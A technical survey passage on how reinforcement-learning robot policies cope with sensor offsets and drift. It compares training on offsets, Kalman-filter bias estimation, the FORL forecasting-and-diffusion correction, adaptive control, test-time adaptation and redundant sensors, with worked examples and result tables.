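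| Study | Reading | Offset or drift | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Position of the block | 5 mm (standard deviation) | 1 mm (standard deviation) |
| Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues | Positions of the box and the pusher | 1 mm (standard deviation) | 1 mm (standard deviation) |
| *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* | Elevation map | Up to 3 cm | Up to 5 cm |
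| Heyrman and colleagues | Elevation map | Up to 5 cm | Up to 10 cm |

### Distrusting a sensor or working out its offset

A policy trained with lasting offsets can learn to rely less on the sensor or, if it has memory, to infer the offset. Suppose the cart has two position sensors. Sensor A has no noise, but its offset varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Sensor B has no offset, but its noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm.

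A memoryless policy can take a weighted average of the two readings and move back by half of it. If $w$ is the weight on sensor A, the mean squared distance from the target is

$$9w^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-w)^2$$

which is lowest at $w = 0.036$. If the error in sensor A were noise of the same size, the best weight would be 0.1. A policy with memory can also use all its earlier readings and moves. The table shows the typical distance from the target after 100 steps when sensor A has its offset:

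| Policy | Error of sensor A in training | What the policy learns | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | None | To use only sensor A | 3 cm |
| Memoryless | Noise of 3 cm | To give sensor A a weight of 0.1 | 0.60 cm |
| Memoryless | Offset of 3 cm | To give sensor A a weight of 0.036 | 0.57 cm |
| With memory | Noise of 3 cm | To average all readings, with a weight of 0.1 on sensor A | 0.31 cm |
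| With memory | Offset of 3 cm | To work out the offset and subtract it | 0.10 cm |

For the memoryless policy, training on noise is almost as good as training on offsets, because both teach it to rely less on sensor A. This would not help if the cart had no other sensor. Only a policy with memory does much better when trained on offsets instead of noise. If trained on noise, it remains 0.3 cm off however long it runs, whereas if trained on offsets, it keeps improving.

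In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) first trained a teacher policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, that had access to the exact terrain. They then trained a student policy with a recurrent network to imitate the teacher using maps with noise, offsets and gaps. When the maps are unreliable, the student relies on what the robot senses through its legs and body, and it seems to have learned to correct the maps as well. The robot completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling.

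In one test, ANYmal walked onto a block of soft foam that looked solid to its sensors. According to *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), the policy's internal estimate of the ground height at first matched the top of the foam. After a foot sank through, the estimate dropped to the solid ground and stayed there. Heyrman and colleagues' policy has no recurrent memory, and they added the map offsets to stop it from relying on the map too much.

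Memory also helped on the physical robot hand, where the recurrent policy achieved a median of 13 rotations, compared with 3.5 and 3 for two memoryless versions. After five seconds, the recurrent policy's memory contained enough information to predict in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The memory had therefore encoded a hidden quantity that stays fixed for an episode, but Andrychowicz and colleagues did not report a similar test for sensor offsets.

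Without memory, training on offsets can fail completely, as it did for the satellite agent of Zhang, Peng and Bai.

### A box that must stop in the right place

Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues tested a recurrent policy with errors up to 4.5 times as large as in training. The errors in the box's measured angle grew in proportion. The robot had 30 seconds to push the box to within 0.75 cm and about 10° of its target. The table gives the success rate and the average time to the target over 1,000 episodes.

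| Standard deviation of the position error | Noise only | Offset only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm, as in training | 99.7%, 4.7 s | 99.0%, 4.8 s |
| 0.3 cm | 99.4%, 5.1 s | 95.7%, 6.2 s |
| 0.45 cm | 99.0%, 5.4 s | 84.5%, 9.1 s |

Offsets still did more harm than noise of the same size, even though the policy had trained on both. But the policy did better than one that treated its readings as correct. With an offset of 0.45 cm, it failed in 15.5% of episodes, whereas a robot that left the box exactly where the target appeared to be would miss in about 29%.

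One possible explanation is that an episode ends as soon as the box is in the right place. If the box seems to be on target and the episode continues, the reading must be wrong, and the robot can try nearby positions. This would explain the longer times, but so would aimless pushing around the target. As in the drone experiment, adding noise to the offset helped, raising the success rate from 84.5% to as much as 91.3%.

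### A humanoid that stopped chasing its position estimate

*From Festival Video to the Stage* comes closest to comparing the two kinds of training on a real robot. Hesham Shehata trained a humanoid to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance. He built eleven versions of the policy, each intended to differ in one respect from the version it was based on.

The second version had trained on zero-mean noise. On the real robot, it followed a false estimate of its position and drifted sideways. It completed the dance only on a foam mat with somebody steadying it by hand. The third version continued training from the second for another 10,000 iterations, with constant offsets in position, orientation and velocity during each episode. The position offset was up to 15 cm along each axis. This version danced for 22 seconds without support on a hard floor and followed its position estimate visibly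 less. It fell in a part of the dance where the robot stands on one leg.

In simulation, the third version earned a lower reward than the second (35.4 versus 40.3) because the reward depends partly on staying in the intended place. Its average position error was 0.53 m, compared with 0.13 m for the second version. Offsets of 15 cm along all three axes combine to only 0.26 m, so following the false position can't fully explain the error. The policy had probably stopped relying on the position estimate almost entirely. Choosing between the two by simulated reward would have selected the second version, which could not dance unsupported.

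The evidence is weak because it comes from a few trials of one robot running successive versions of one policy. The second and third versions also danced on different floors, and every version fell on foam when nobody held the robot. The third version had trained for longer too. A fairer test would have given the second version the same amount of extra training with zero-mean noise and run both on the hard floor.

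Training on offsets also wasn't necessary in the final stages. Shehata switched the offsets off to export the policy and never switched them back on, so all later versions trained without them. The fifth version, which had smaller leg movements and stayed in place, completed the full dance three times in a row. The later versions were derived from the third and may have kept some of its cautious movement, but the data can't separate this from the effect of the easier choreography.

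### Memory when sensors drop out

Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, studied which kinds of memory help when sensors fail. Their title mentions "sensor drift", but the sensors in their experiments drop out and recover rather than shift. Each sensor is either working or not, and so is the group it belongs to, for example because several sensors share a cable. A reading gets through only if both are working. If $p$ is the probability of failing at each step and $q$ the probability of recovering, the share of time that a sensor delivers readings is

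$$\pi = \frac{q_{\text{sensor}}}{p_{\text{sensor}} + q_{\text{sensor}}} \cdot \frac{q_{\text{group}}}{p_{\text{group}} + q_{\text{group}}}$$

In the experiments, single sensors had a 1% chance of failing and groups of sensors had a 55% chance. Both had a 90% chance of recovering, so the sensors worked about 61% of the time.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm that such failures can do. Let $S$ be the discounted sum, over all steps, of the return lost by choosing an action from incomplete readings, and let $\mu_S$ be its average. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

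$$S \le \mu_S + C \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{1-\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} + \frac{4}{3}\,\tau \ln\frac{2}{\delta},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right\}, \qquad \mu_S \le \frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i (1-\pi_i)\,\bar{h}_i$$

- $L_\pi$ limits how much a change in the readings can change the policy's actions.
- $L_Q$ limits how much a change in the action can change the return.
- $\bar{h}_i$ is the average size of sensor $i$'s reading, and $1-\pi_i$ is the share of time it is missing.
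- $C$ is the largest possible loss from a single step.
- $\tau$ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the system's starting condition no longer matters.

The bound on the average loss depends on how often a sensor is missing, but not on how long each outage lasts. A single outage of 1,000 steps counts the same as 1,000 outages of one step. Longer outages increase $\tau$, and the bound then allows the loss in a particular run to be further above the average. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 95% confidence, the second part of the bound reaches its maximum of $100\,C$, which allows for the largest possible loss at every step, once $\tau$ is about nine steps.

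By the same reasoning, an offset $b$ in one sensor causes a loss of at most $L_Q L_\pi |b|$ at each step and a discounted total loss of at most $L_Q L_\pi |b|/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is the same whether or not the error changes sign from step to step, so, like the smoothness limit on a single action, it cannot explain why an offset does more harm than noise.

The experiments compared a memoryless network with six networks that use earlier readings, on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. All of them learned with PPO for a million steps. With working sensors, the memoryless network was often the best. With failing sensors, the ranking was roughly as follows:

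1. The standard transformer, which can look back at any recent reading directly, had the highest median return on all four robots.
2. Recurrent networks and similar models, which compress the past into a running summary, occasionally beat the memoryless network by a small margin. More often, they had more very poor episodes.
3. The memoryless network lost the most on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d.

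UniTS, a transformer that mostly processes each sensor separately, did poorly throughout. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that the standard transformer did well because it can pick out the available readings and skip the gaps.

These results provide little evidence about lasting offsets. The simulator set missing readings to zero and added a marker for each one, so the agents' input showed which sensors had failed. A silent offset has no marker, so a network cannot identify which readings to skip. If the offset is present from the start of the episode, the network also has no earlier correct reading to use.

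The outages were also very short, with a failed group recovering after 1.1 steps on average. One step after a failure, a group had a 10% chance of being down, compared with 38% at a random moment. These group failures were therefore less persistent than if the simulator had drawn each step independently, although the paper describes its failures as persistent. The same failures occurred in training and testing, so the observation function did not drift either.

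### One policy for many sensor positions

Training can also vary a sensor's position, which is part of the observation function. Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, did this in two simulations. In one, the policy uses eight sensors and four actuators to calm a chaotic wave. In the other, it uses six sensors and three air jets to steady the lift of a wing.

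The dataset contains the full state of the fluid, so the researchers could calculate what a sensor at any position would have read. During training, they repeatedly moved the sensors by random amounts and gave the policy the new positions. A second network turned those positions into the weights of the policy network, so each layout in effect had its own policy.

Policies trained on one sensor layout lost much of their return when the sensors moved slightly. Even the version that received the new positions as an input lost much of its return, because it had never learned to use them. The policy trained on many layouts kept its performance in both simulations.

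However, the test layouts were similar to those in training, with about 95% of each sensor's shifts within the training range. The policy also had no memory and needed the sensors' exact positions, so the method suits an engineer who moves a sensor on purpose and measures its new position. If somebody knocks a sensor out of place without noticing, the policy receives the wrong position.

### Drift that training did not include

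Training on lasting errors still prepares a policy only for the errors its designers thought of. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) tested four-legged robots with errors in their estimated velocity, which misalign the elevation map. When the errors rose from zero to four times the usual training level, the success rate of a policy that relied on the map fell by 51.7%. With distance sensors in the feet instead, it fell by 24.3%.

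Drift of an unexpected form can be worse than drift of an unexpected size. Suppose the cart with two sensors has trained on constant offsets and learned to subtract the average difference between sensors A and B so far. If the offset of sensor A now grows by 0.1 cm per step, it reaches 10 cm after 100 steps, but the average difference is only about 5 cm, so the cart is about 5 cm from the target. The memoryless policy, which just gives sensor A little weight, would typically be less than 1 cm away. Training on wandering and growing offsets as well would teach the policy to give more weight to recent differences, but its estimate would be less accurate when the offset is constant.

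Training cannot supply information that the sensors lack, such as the absolute position of a robot that senses only its own body. The tenth version of the dancing humanoid later performed for 9.7 minutes without falling, but ended about 1.5 m behind its starting point. Shehata thinks it was following slow drift in its position estimate and suggests training it on offsets again. This might stop the robot from following the drift, but it would not help the robot find its place on the stage. The version trained on offsets was already half a metre out of place on average in simulated episodes of at most ten seconds.

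## Estimating the offset and correcting for it

A designer can also correct the reading before the policy receives it, without changing or retraining the policy. If a sensor reads 3 cm too high and an estimator estimates the offset at 2.8 cm, subtracting the estimate leaves an error of 0.2 cm. The policy's performance then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

### A Kalman filter with the offset in its state

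The standard estimator for a slowly changing offset is the Kalman filter, which keeps a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty and updates both with every reading. For the cart, the filter's state is $x = (s, b)$, the position and the offset. At each step, the filter first predicts the new state:

$$\hat{x}^- = F\hat{x} + \begin{bmatrix} a \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P^- = F P F^\top + Q$$

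Here $F$ describes how the state changes without a command, $P$ is the covariance matrix of the estimation error, and $Q$ is the uncertainty that each step adds. The part of $Q$ that belongs to the offset is $q$, the assumed variance of its drift per step. The filter then compares the actual reading $o$ with the predicted one:

$$K = P^- H^\top (H P^- H^\top + R)^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K(o - H\hat{x}^-), \qquad P = (I - KH)P^-$$

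$H$ converts a state into the expected reading, and $R$ is the variance of the sensor noise. The gain $K$ determines how much a difference between the actual and expected readings changes the estimates of position and offset. *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) explains that the filter uses the gain that minimises the mean squared error. The filter can't correct for an offset that is not identifiable.

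Take again the cart whose sensor A has only an offset and whose sensor B has only noise of 1 cm. Suppose also that the wheels slip so badly that the commands provide no useful information. The difference $d$ between the two readings is then the offset plus noise, and the filter has only one unknown:

$$P^- = P + q, \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + 1}, \qquad \hat{b} \leftarrow \hat{b} + K(d - \hat{b}), \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)P^-$$

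If offsets are typically 3 cm and the assumed drift is 0.1 cm per step, the filter starts with $\hat{b} = 0$, $P = 9$ and $q = 0.01$. The first difference is 2.8 cm and the gain is 0.90, so the estimate rises to 2.52 cm. The second difference is 3.3 cm, but the gain has fallen to 0.48, so the estimate rises only to 2.89 cm. The gain eventually settles at about 0.095.

That final gain depends on the assumed drift. The table shows the error that remains because of sensor noise, and how far the estimate eventually lags behind an offset that really grows by 0.01 cm per step:

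| Assumed drift per step | Final gain | Error from noise | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 cm | 0.001 | 0.02 cm | 10 cm |
| 0.01 cm | 0.010 | 0.07 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 0.1 cm | 0.095 | 0.22 cm | 0.10 cm |
| 1 cm | 0.618 | 0.67 cm | 0.006 cm |

A filter that assumes too little drift averages away the noise but misses the drift, while one that assumes too much follows the drift closely but passes most of the noise on to the policy. For this ramp, the third row is best, with a typical total error of 0.24 cm.

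Designers settle this trade-off in different ways. *Saying goodbyes to rotating your phone* (2024) estimates the bias of a magnetometer, the sensor behind a phone's compass, and keeps the assumed drift low so that the estimate is stable once it has converged. It assumes a drift of 2 microteslas per step and noise of 200, which gives a final gain of about 1%, as in the second row. For walking robots, *Four Simple Proprioceptive Estimators for Legged Robots* (2026) warns that the bias may not stay constant on long runs, at changing temperatures or with cheap sensors, and lets it wander at random instead.

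Assuming zero drift is risky even for a constant bias. *Autonomous Orbit Determination via Kalman Filtering of Gravity Gradients* (2016) adds a small artificial drift in that case to stop the filter from diverging. Without this drift, the cart's gain after 10,000 readings would be about 0.0001, and the filter would hardly react if the sensor then shifted.

If the drift is steady, the filter can also estimate its rate. *Automated Continuous Force-Torque Sensor Bias Estimation* (2024) does this for a force-torque sensor, assuming the drift doesn't accelerate. Estimating the rate keeps the offset estimate from lagging behind a steady drift, but the filter has to estimate one more unknown from the same noisy data.

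The usual way to choose the noise levels is trial and error, according to *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* (2021). *Stabilizing Fast Dynamical Systems Using Time-of-Flight Cameras* (2026) automates the tuning of a filter that tracks a wandering disturbance in the physics rather than a sensor offset. It looks for the settings with which the filter best predicts the next measurement in two recordings of a balancing pendulum, then checks them on a third. The resulting values need not match the physical noise.

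### FORL: forecasts and proposals

The ball in the maze tests of Ada and colleagues is a poor fit for such a filter. It has no second sensor, and its offset jumps from one episode to the next. The evidence about its position can also point to four separate regions, and the average of four regions may lie inside a wall. Their method, FORL, combines two sources of information:

1. Before a block of episodes, a pretrained forecasting model called Lag-Llama receives the true offsets of past episodes. It produces many possible offsets for each coming episode, separately for each coordinate.
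2. When an episode starts, FORL subtracts the average forecast from every reading. It does this for the first 128 steps in the ball mazes and 256 in the ant mazes.
3. After that, a diffusion model looks at the actions and the changes in the readings over the last 128 or 256 steps. A constant offset cancels out of those changes. The model starts from random noise and turns it into 50 proposals for the true state.
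4. A selection rule combines the forecasts and the proposals into one estimate, which the unchanged policy receives as its input.

The diffusion model trains on the ordinary offline dataset, without any offsets. The selection rule needs no training. If $x_i$ are the proposed states and $y_j$ are the states implied by the forecasts (the reading minus each forecast offset), the estimate for coordinate $d$ is

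$$z_d = y_{j^*,d}, \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j \Bigl( \min_i \lvert x_{i,d} - y_{j,d} \rvert \Bigr)$$

In each coordinate, this is the forecast that lies closest to any proposal.

Suppose the ball is at (3.8, 6.1) and its reading is (7.0, 5.0). The diffusion model proposes three places: (3.8, 6.1), (1.0, 2.0) and (8.0, 6.0). The forecaster supplies three possible offsets:

| Forecast offset | Implied position | Gap to nearest proposal, first coordinate | Gap, second coordinate |
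|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, −0.5) | (5.0, 5.5) | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| (2.6, −1.2) | (4.4, 6.2) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| (3.1, −2.0) | (3.9, 7.0) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gap is smallest in the third row for the first coordinate and in the second row for the second coordinate, so the estimate is (3.9, 6.2), which is 0.14 units from the true position. Subtracting the average forecast would have given (4.4, 6.2), an error of 0.65.

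The rule can also go wrong in two ways. In this example, if the diffusion model had made a fourth proposal at (5.0, 2.0), the rule would have chosen 5.0 for the first coordinate and kept 6.2 for the second. No proposal supports that combination, and its error of 1.2 is larger than the average forecast's. The rule also cannot choose a position outside the forecasts, so if all of them are far off, even a perfect proposal does not help much.

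Ada and colleagues tried other rules, including one that weights every forecast by how densely the proposals cluster around it. This rule scored slightly higher than the closest-match rule in the medium ball maze and the smallest ant maze, and clearly higher in the medium ant maze (57.1 versus 48.7). But it scored much lower in the large ball maze (16.2 versus 38.8) and in a task where a robot arm moves a cube (8.2 versus 45.7).

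### How much the correction recovers

The table gives normalised scores averaged over the five sources of offsets. The policy is Diffusion-QL, except in the cube task, which uses flow Q-learning. The "proposals only" column uses the diffusion model alone, without information about past offsets.

| Task | No correction | Forecasts only | Proposals only | Both (FORL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
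| Ball, large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 38.8 |
| Ant, smallest maze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 53.6 | 75.1 |
| Ant, medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 5.0 | 48.7 |
| Ant, large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 34.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | not reported | 21.3 |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 0.1 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 45.7 |

FORL has the highest average in every task. In the large ball maze, neither the proposals nor the forecasts score well alone, but together they reach 38.8. The proposals can be accurate but may belong to the wrong part of the maze, while the forecasts tend to be in roughly the right area but imprecise. In one large-maze task, the average position error was 3.68 units with proposals only, 1.76 with forecasts only and 0.87 with both. The largest error fell from 6.28 units with forecasts only to 2.40 with FORL.

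Without past offsets, the diffusion model alone averaged 27 over the five mazes, half of FORL's 54 but well above the uncorrected policy's 11. It did worse than the uncorrected policy only in the medium ant maze, where it scored 5.0 against 18.9. One remedy is to give the forecaster the diffusion model's past estimates in place of true offsets. With the selection rule added, this raised the score in that maze to 33.7 but lowered it in the other four, most of all in the medium ball maze, where it fell from 57.1 to 35.4.

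FORL also coped with offsets that change every 50 steps:

| Task | No correction | Forecasts only | Proposals only | Both (FORL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, medium maze | 8.7 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 73.3 |
| Ant, smallest maze | 38.7 | 69.3 | 51.2 | 80.8 |
| Ant, medium maze | 17.2 | 51.5 | 24.6 | 54.1 |
| Ant, large maze | 5.2 | 21.0 | 9.8 | 37.6 |

The forecasts did better in all four mazes when the offset jumped every 50 steps than when it was constant, probably because a bad forecast then causes errors for only 50 steps instead of a whole episode. One might expect worse results, because each jump looks like a sudden move in the diffusion model's input, and the model's 128-step window in the ball maze contains two or three jumps. Between jumps, the changes in the readings don't depend on the offset.

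### When a correction makes the error larger

Subtracting an estimate $\hat{b}$ from a reading with offset $b$ leaves an error of $b - \hat{b}$. If the offset is 0.5 and the estimate is 3, the correction turns an error of 0.5 into one of −2.5. The risk of making the error larger is greatest when the offset is small.

It may explain FORL's clearest failure. With offsets from Australian electricity demand, RORL scored 80.7 in the medium ball maze without correction and 52.7 with FORL. Two ordinary policies also did worse with FORL, with TD3+BC falling from 37.4 to 22.1 and IQL from 39.5 to 19.5. Only Diffusion-QL improved, from 30.2 to 63.3. Some offsets from this source are probably close to zero, and its forecasts were the second least accurate of the five. When the offsets changed every 50 steps, even Diffusion-QL did worse with FORL on this source, scoring 17.8 compared with 31.6 without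 correction.

Exchange rates were the hardest source to forecast. In the medium maze, RORL scored 60.9 on its own. Subtracting the forecasts reduced this to 10.0, and adding the diffusion model, as FORL does, raised it to 61.2. FORL therefore made up for the poor forecasts, but it scored about the same as RORL with no correction.

A more cautious correction would subtract only part of the forecast offset. Suppose the offsets and the forecast errors are independent and both are typically 3 units. Subtracting the whole forecast leaves a typical error of 3 units, the same as making no correction, whereas subtracting half leaves 2.1. A Kalman filter makes this adjustment automatically because its gain depends on the uncertainty of the estimate. FORL always subtracts a full forecast offset, but its samples indicate the forecaster's uncertainty, so a later version could use them to set the size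 of the correction.

The other main limit is that FORL assumes the error is additive. Ada and colleagues ran a preliminary test that combined the offset with a scale error, using factors of roughly 0.8 to 1.3. FORL scored 34.0 in the large ball maze, close to its 38.8 with offsets alone, while the uncorrected policy scored 1.8. The method seems to tolerate a moderate scale error, though they did not repeat this test with five random seeds as they did the others. FORL has no mechanism to correct for a camera moved to a new viewpoint.

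### A robust policy behind the correction

RORL combined with FORL reached 71.9 in the large ball maze, the best result there. The table compares its average scores with those of Diffusion-QL:

| Maze and policy | No correction | Forecasts only | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Diffusion-QL | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| Large, RORL | 2.8 | 21.6 | 71.9 |
| Medium, Diffusion-QL | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 |
| Medium, RORL | 50.0 | 62.8 | 97.0 |

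Robust training and correction should complement each other, because correction shrinks the error and a robust policy may tolerate the rest. In the cart example, the policy $a = -o/2$, starting on target, had a worst-case value of about −765 for errors of up to 10 cm. If an estimator is guaranteed to find the offset to within 2 cm, the worst-case value rises to about −31.

In the large maze, RORL had no advantage over Diffusion-QL without correction, but it led by 14.5 points with forecasts and 33.1 with FORL. In the medium maze, its lead was largest without correction, at 40.0 points, and shrank to 22.9. This may be because RORL could tolerate many of the uncorrected offsets in the medium maze but needed the correction first in the large one.

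RORL's formal perturbation set doesn't explain the result, because FORL's average remaining error in one large-maze task was still about 30 times the set's radius. Part of the advantage may come from RORL's other differences from Diffusion-QL, such as its longer training.

*Learning to Reuse Policies in State Evolvable Environments* provides separate support for the idea. Zhang and colleagues reconstruct the readings of missing sensors and argue theoretically that a robust policy reduces the harm from reconstruction errors. They also train a second policy offline for the new set of sensors, using experience from the old set, and automatically adjust the weight of each policy. In their benchmarks, the combination performed about twice as well as the strongest alternative.

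### Updating the observation model during use

Unlike FORL, whose models stay fixed after training, Nuchkrua and Boonto's controller keeps revising its model of the sensors while it runs. It uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model of the system, carries out the first action, and then replans. In their simulation, one of two variables must follow a wave, the other must stay at zero, and both must stay between −3 and 3. After step 300, the measurement matrix drifts while the physics stays the same.

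At each step, the controller measures how surprising the new reading is under its current model:

$$S_t = -\log p_{\theta_t}(o_{t+1} \mid z_t, u_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is its estimate of the state, $u_t$ its action and $\theta_t$ the parameters of its model. It changes the parameters in the direction that would have made the reading less surprising, with a limit on the size of each change. When a reading is very surprising, it also stays further from the safety limits until the model has adapted.

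A controller with a fixed model followed the wave with a persistent error. A robust controller stayed within the safety limits but had the same tracking problem, because acting cautiously doesn't correct a biased reading. The adaptive controller restored accurate tracking. When Nuchkrua and Boonto removed either its limit on model changes or its extra safety margin, it tracked less accurately or broke the safety limits.

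This is a small simulated system, and its controller starts with a good model. A harder problem is deciding which part of the model to change. If a sensor on the cart starts to overstate distances by 35%, a command to move 1 cm changes the reading by 1.35 cm, exactly as if the motor had become stronger. The method updates its models of the physics, the actuator and the sensors together. If it changed the motor model instead of the sensor model, it would predict the readings perfectly but make the cart follow a wave only 74% as large as intended.

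Two assumptions in the theory also limit how far the results apply to a sensor that never stops drifting. The proofs assume that the estimation error stays bounded during adaptation, which is much of what one would want them to show. They also assume that step sizes shrink over time, so the updates would eventually become too small to keep up with the drift, as in a Kalman filter that assumes no drift.

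### Changing the policy during use

Some recent methods adapt the policy instead of correcting its input. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, use the critic from training in place of rewards. Every 128 steps, their method, TEMPO, changes the policy slightly so that the critic predicts a higher return. The updates mainly use recent observations for which the critic predicts a low return, and they favour actions for which its predictions are less certain, to avoid relying on overconfident ones.

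In simulation, TEMPO improved walking with added weight and on slippery or rough ground. On a real four-legged robot with weights on its legs, four minutes of adaptation raised the average score from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. Alfarra and colleagues mention degraded sensing as a motivation, but the tests they report change the robot's load or the ground.

The method would probably not correct a sensor offset on the cart. The critic receives the same readings as the policy, so it predicts the highest return when the reading is zero. With an offset of 1 cm, maximising that prediction still brings the cart to rest at −1 cm. On a robot with dozens of sensors, a false reading might conflict with the others and lower the critic's prediction, but this possibility would need to be tested.

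The ensemble of Lemmel and colleagues does use such conflicts between sensors. It consists of several recurrent policies that learned the task from 50 recorded runs, each with a different random selection of the sensors. Every member proposes an action $\mu_n$ with a variance $\sigma_n^2$ that expresses its uncertainty. The ensemble combines the proposals one after another, much like a Kalman filter:

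$$k_n = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_n^2}, \qquad \bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + k_n(\mu_n - \bar\mu)$$

If the combined action so far is 1.0 with a variance of 0.1, and the next member proposes 3.0 with a variance of 0.9, the gain is 0.1 and the new combined action is 1.2. After each step, every member learns to act a little more like the combined policy, so the members with the faulty sensor learn from those with good ones.

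With an offset of 0.1 in one joint angle, ensembles whose members each received 50% or 70% of the sensor readings recovered almost all of their original performance within 100 episodes. When every member received every reading, the ensemble did not recover, because all its members had the same false reading and so their consensus was wrong. Recovery from a sensor stuck at zero was only partial. The simulated robot could not walk at first, so a real one might fall repeatedly while it learned. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested faults in several sensors at once. If most members used a faulty sensor, the same process could train the rest to reproduce the error.

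### Recalibration and redundant sensors

Scheduled recalibration is simpler than any of these methods. It measures the offset against a known reference, so it needs no model of the physics or guess about the pattern of the drift. But the machine may have to stop for each calibration, and the error grows again until the next one.

FORL can at best make calibrations less frequent, because its forecasts need true past offsets. Suppose the cart tolerates an error of 2 cm and its sensor drifts by 1 mm per hour, so it needs recalibrating every 20 hours. If earlier calibrations reveal the rate of drift to within 10%, subtracting the expected drift leaves an error that grows by at most 0.1 mm per hour, and the cart can go 200 hours between calibrations. If the offset instead moves up or down at random, past calibrations contain no information about its next move. The best forecast is then the last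 measured offset, so forecasting does no better than ordinary recalibration. Ada and colleagues don't list this forecast among their baselines, so their results don't show how much a learned forecaster improves on it.

Redundant sensors work between calibrations and need no forecast. If three sensors measure the cart's position as 10, 10 and 13 cm, the median is 10 cm and the third sensor is probably wrong. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that one is faulty but not which one. Extra sensors add cost and weight, and they help only if their errors are independent. If heat shifts all three by 3 cm, they all read 13 cm, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. A different kind of sensor or an occasional check against a fixed landmark gives better protection than another copy of the same sensor.
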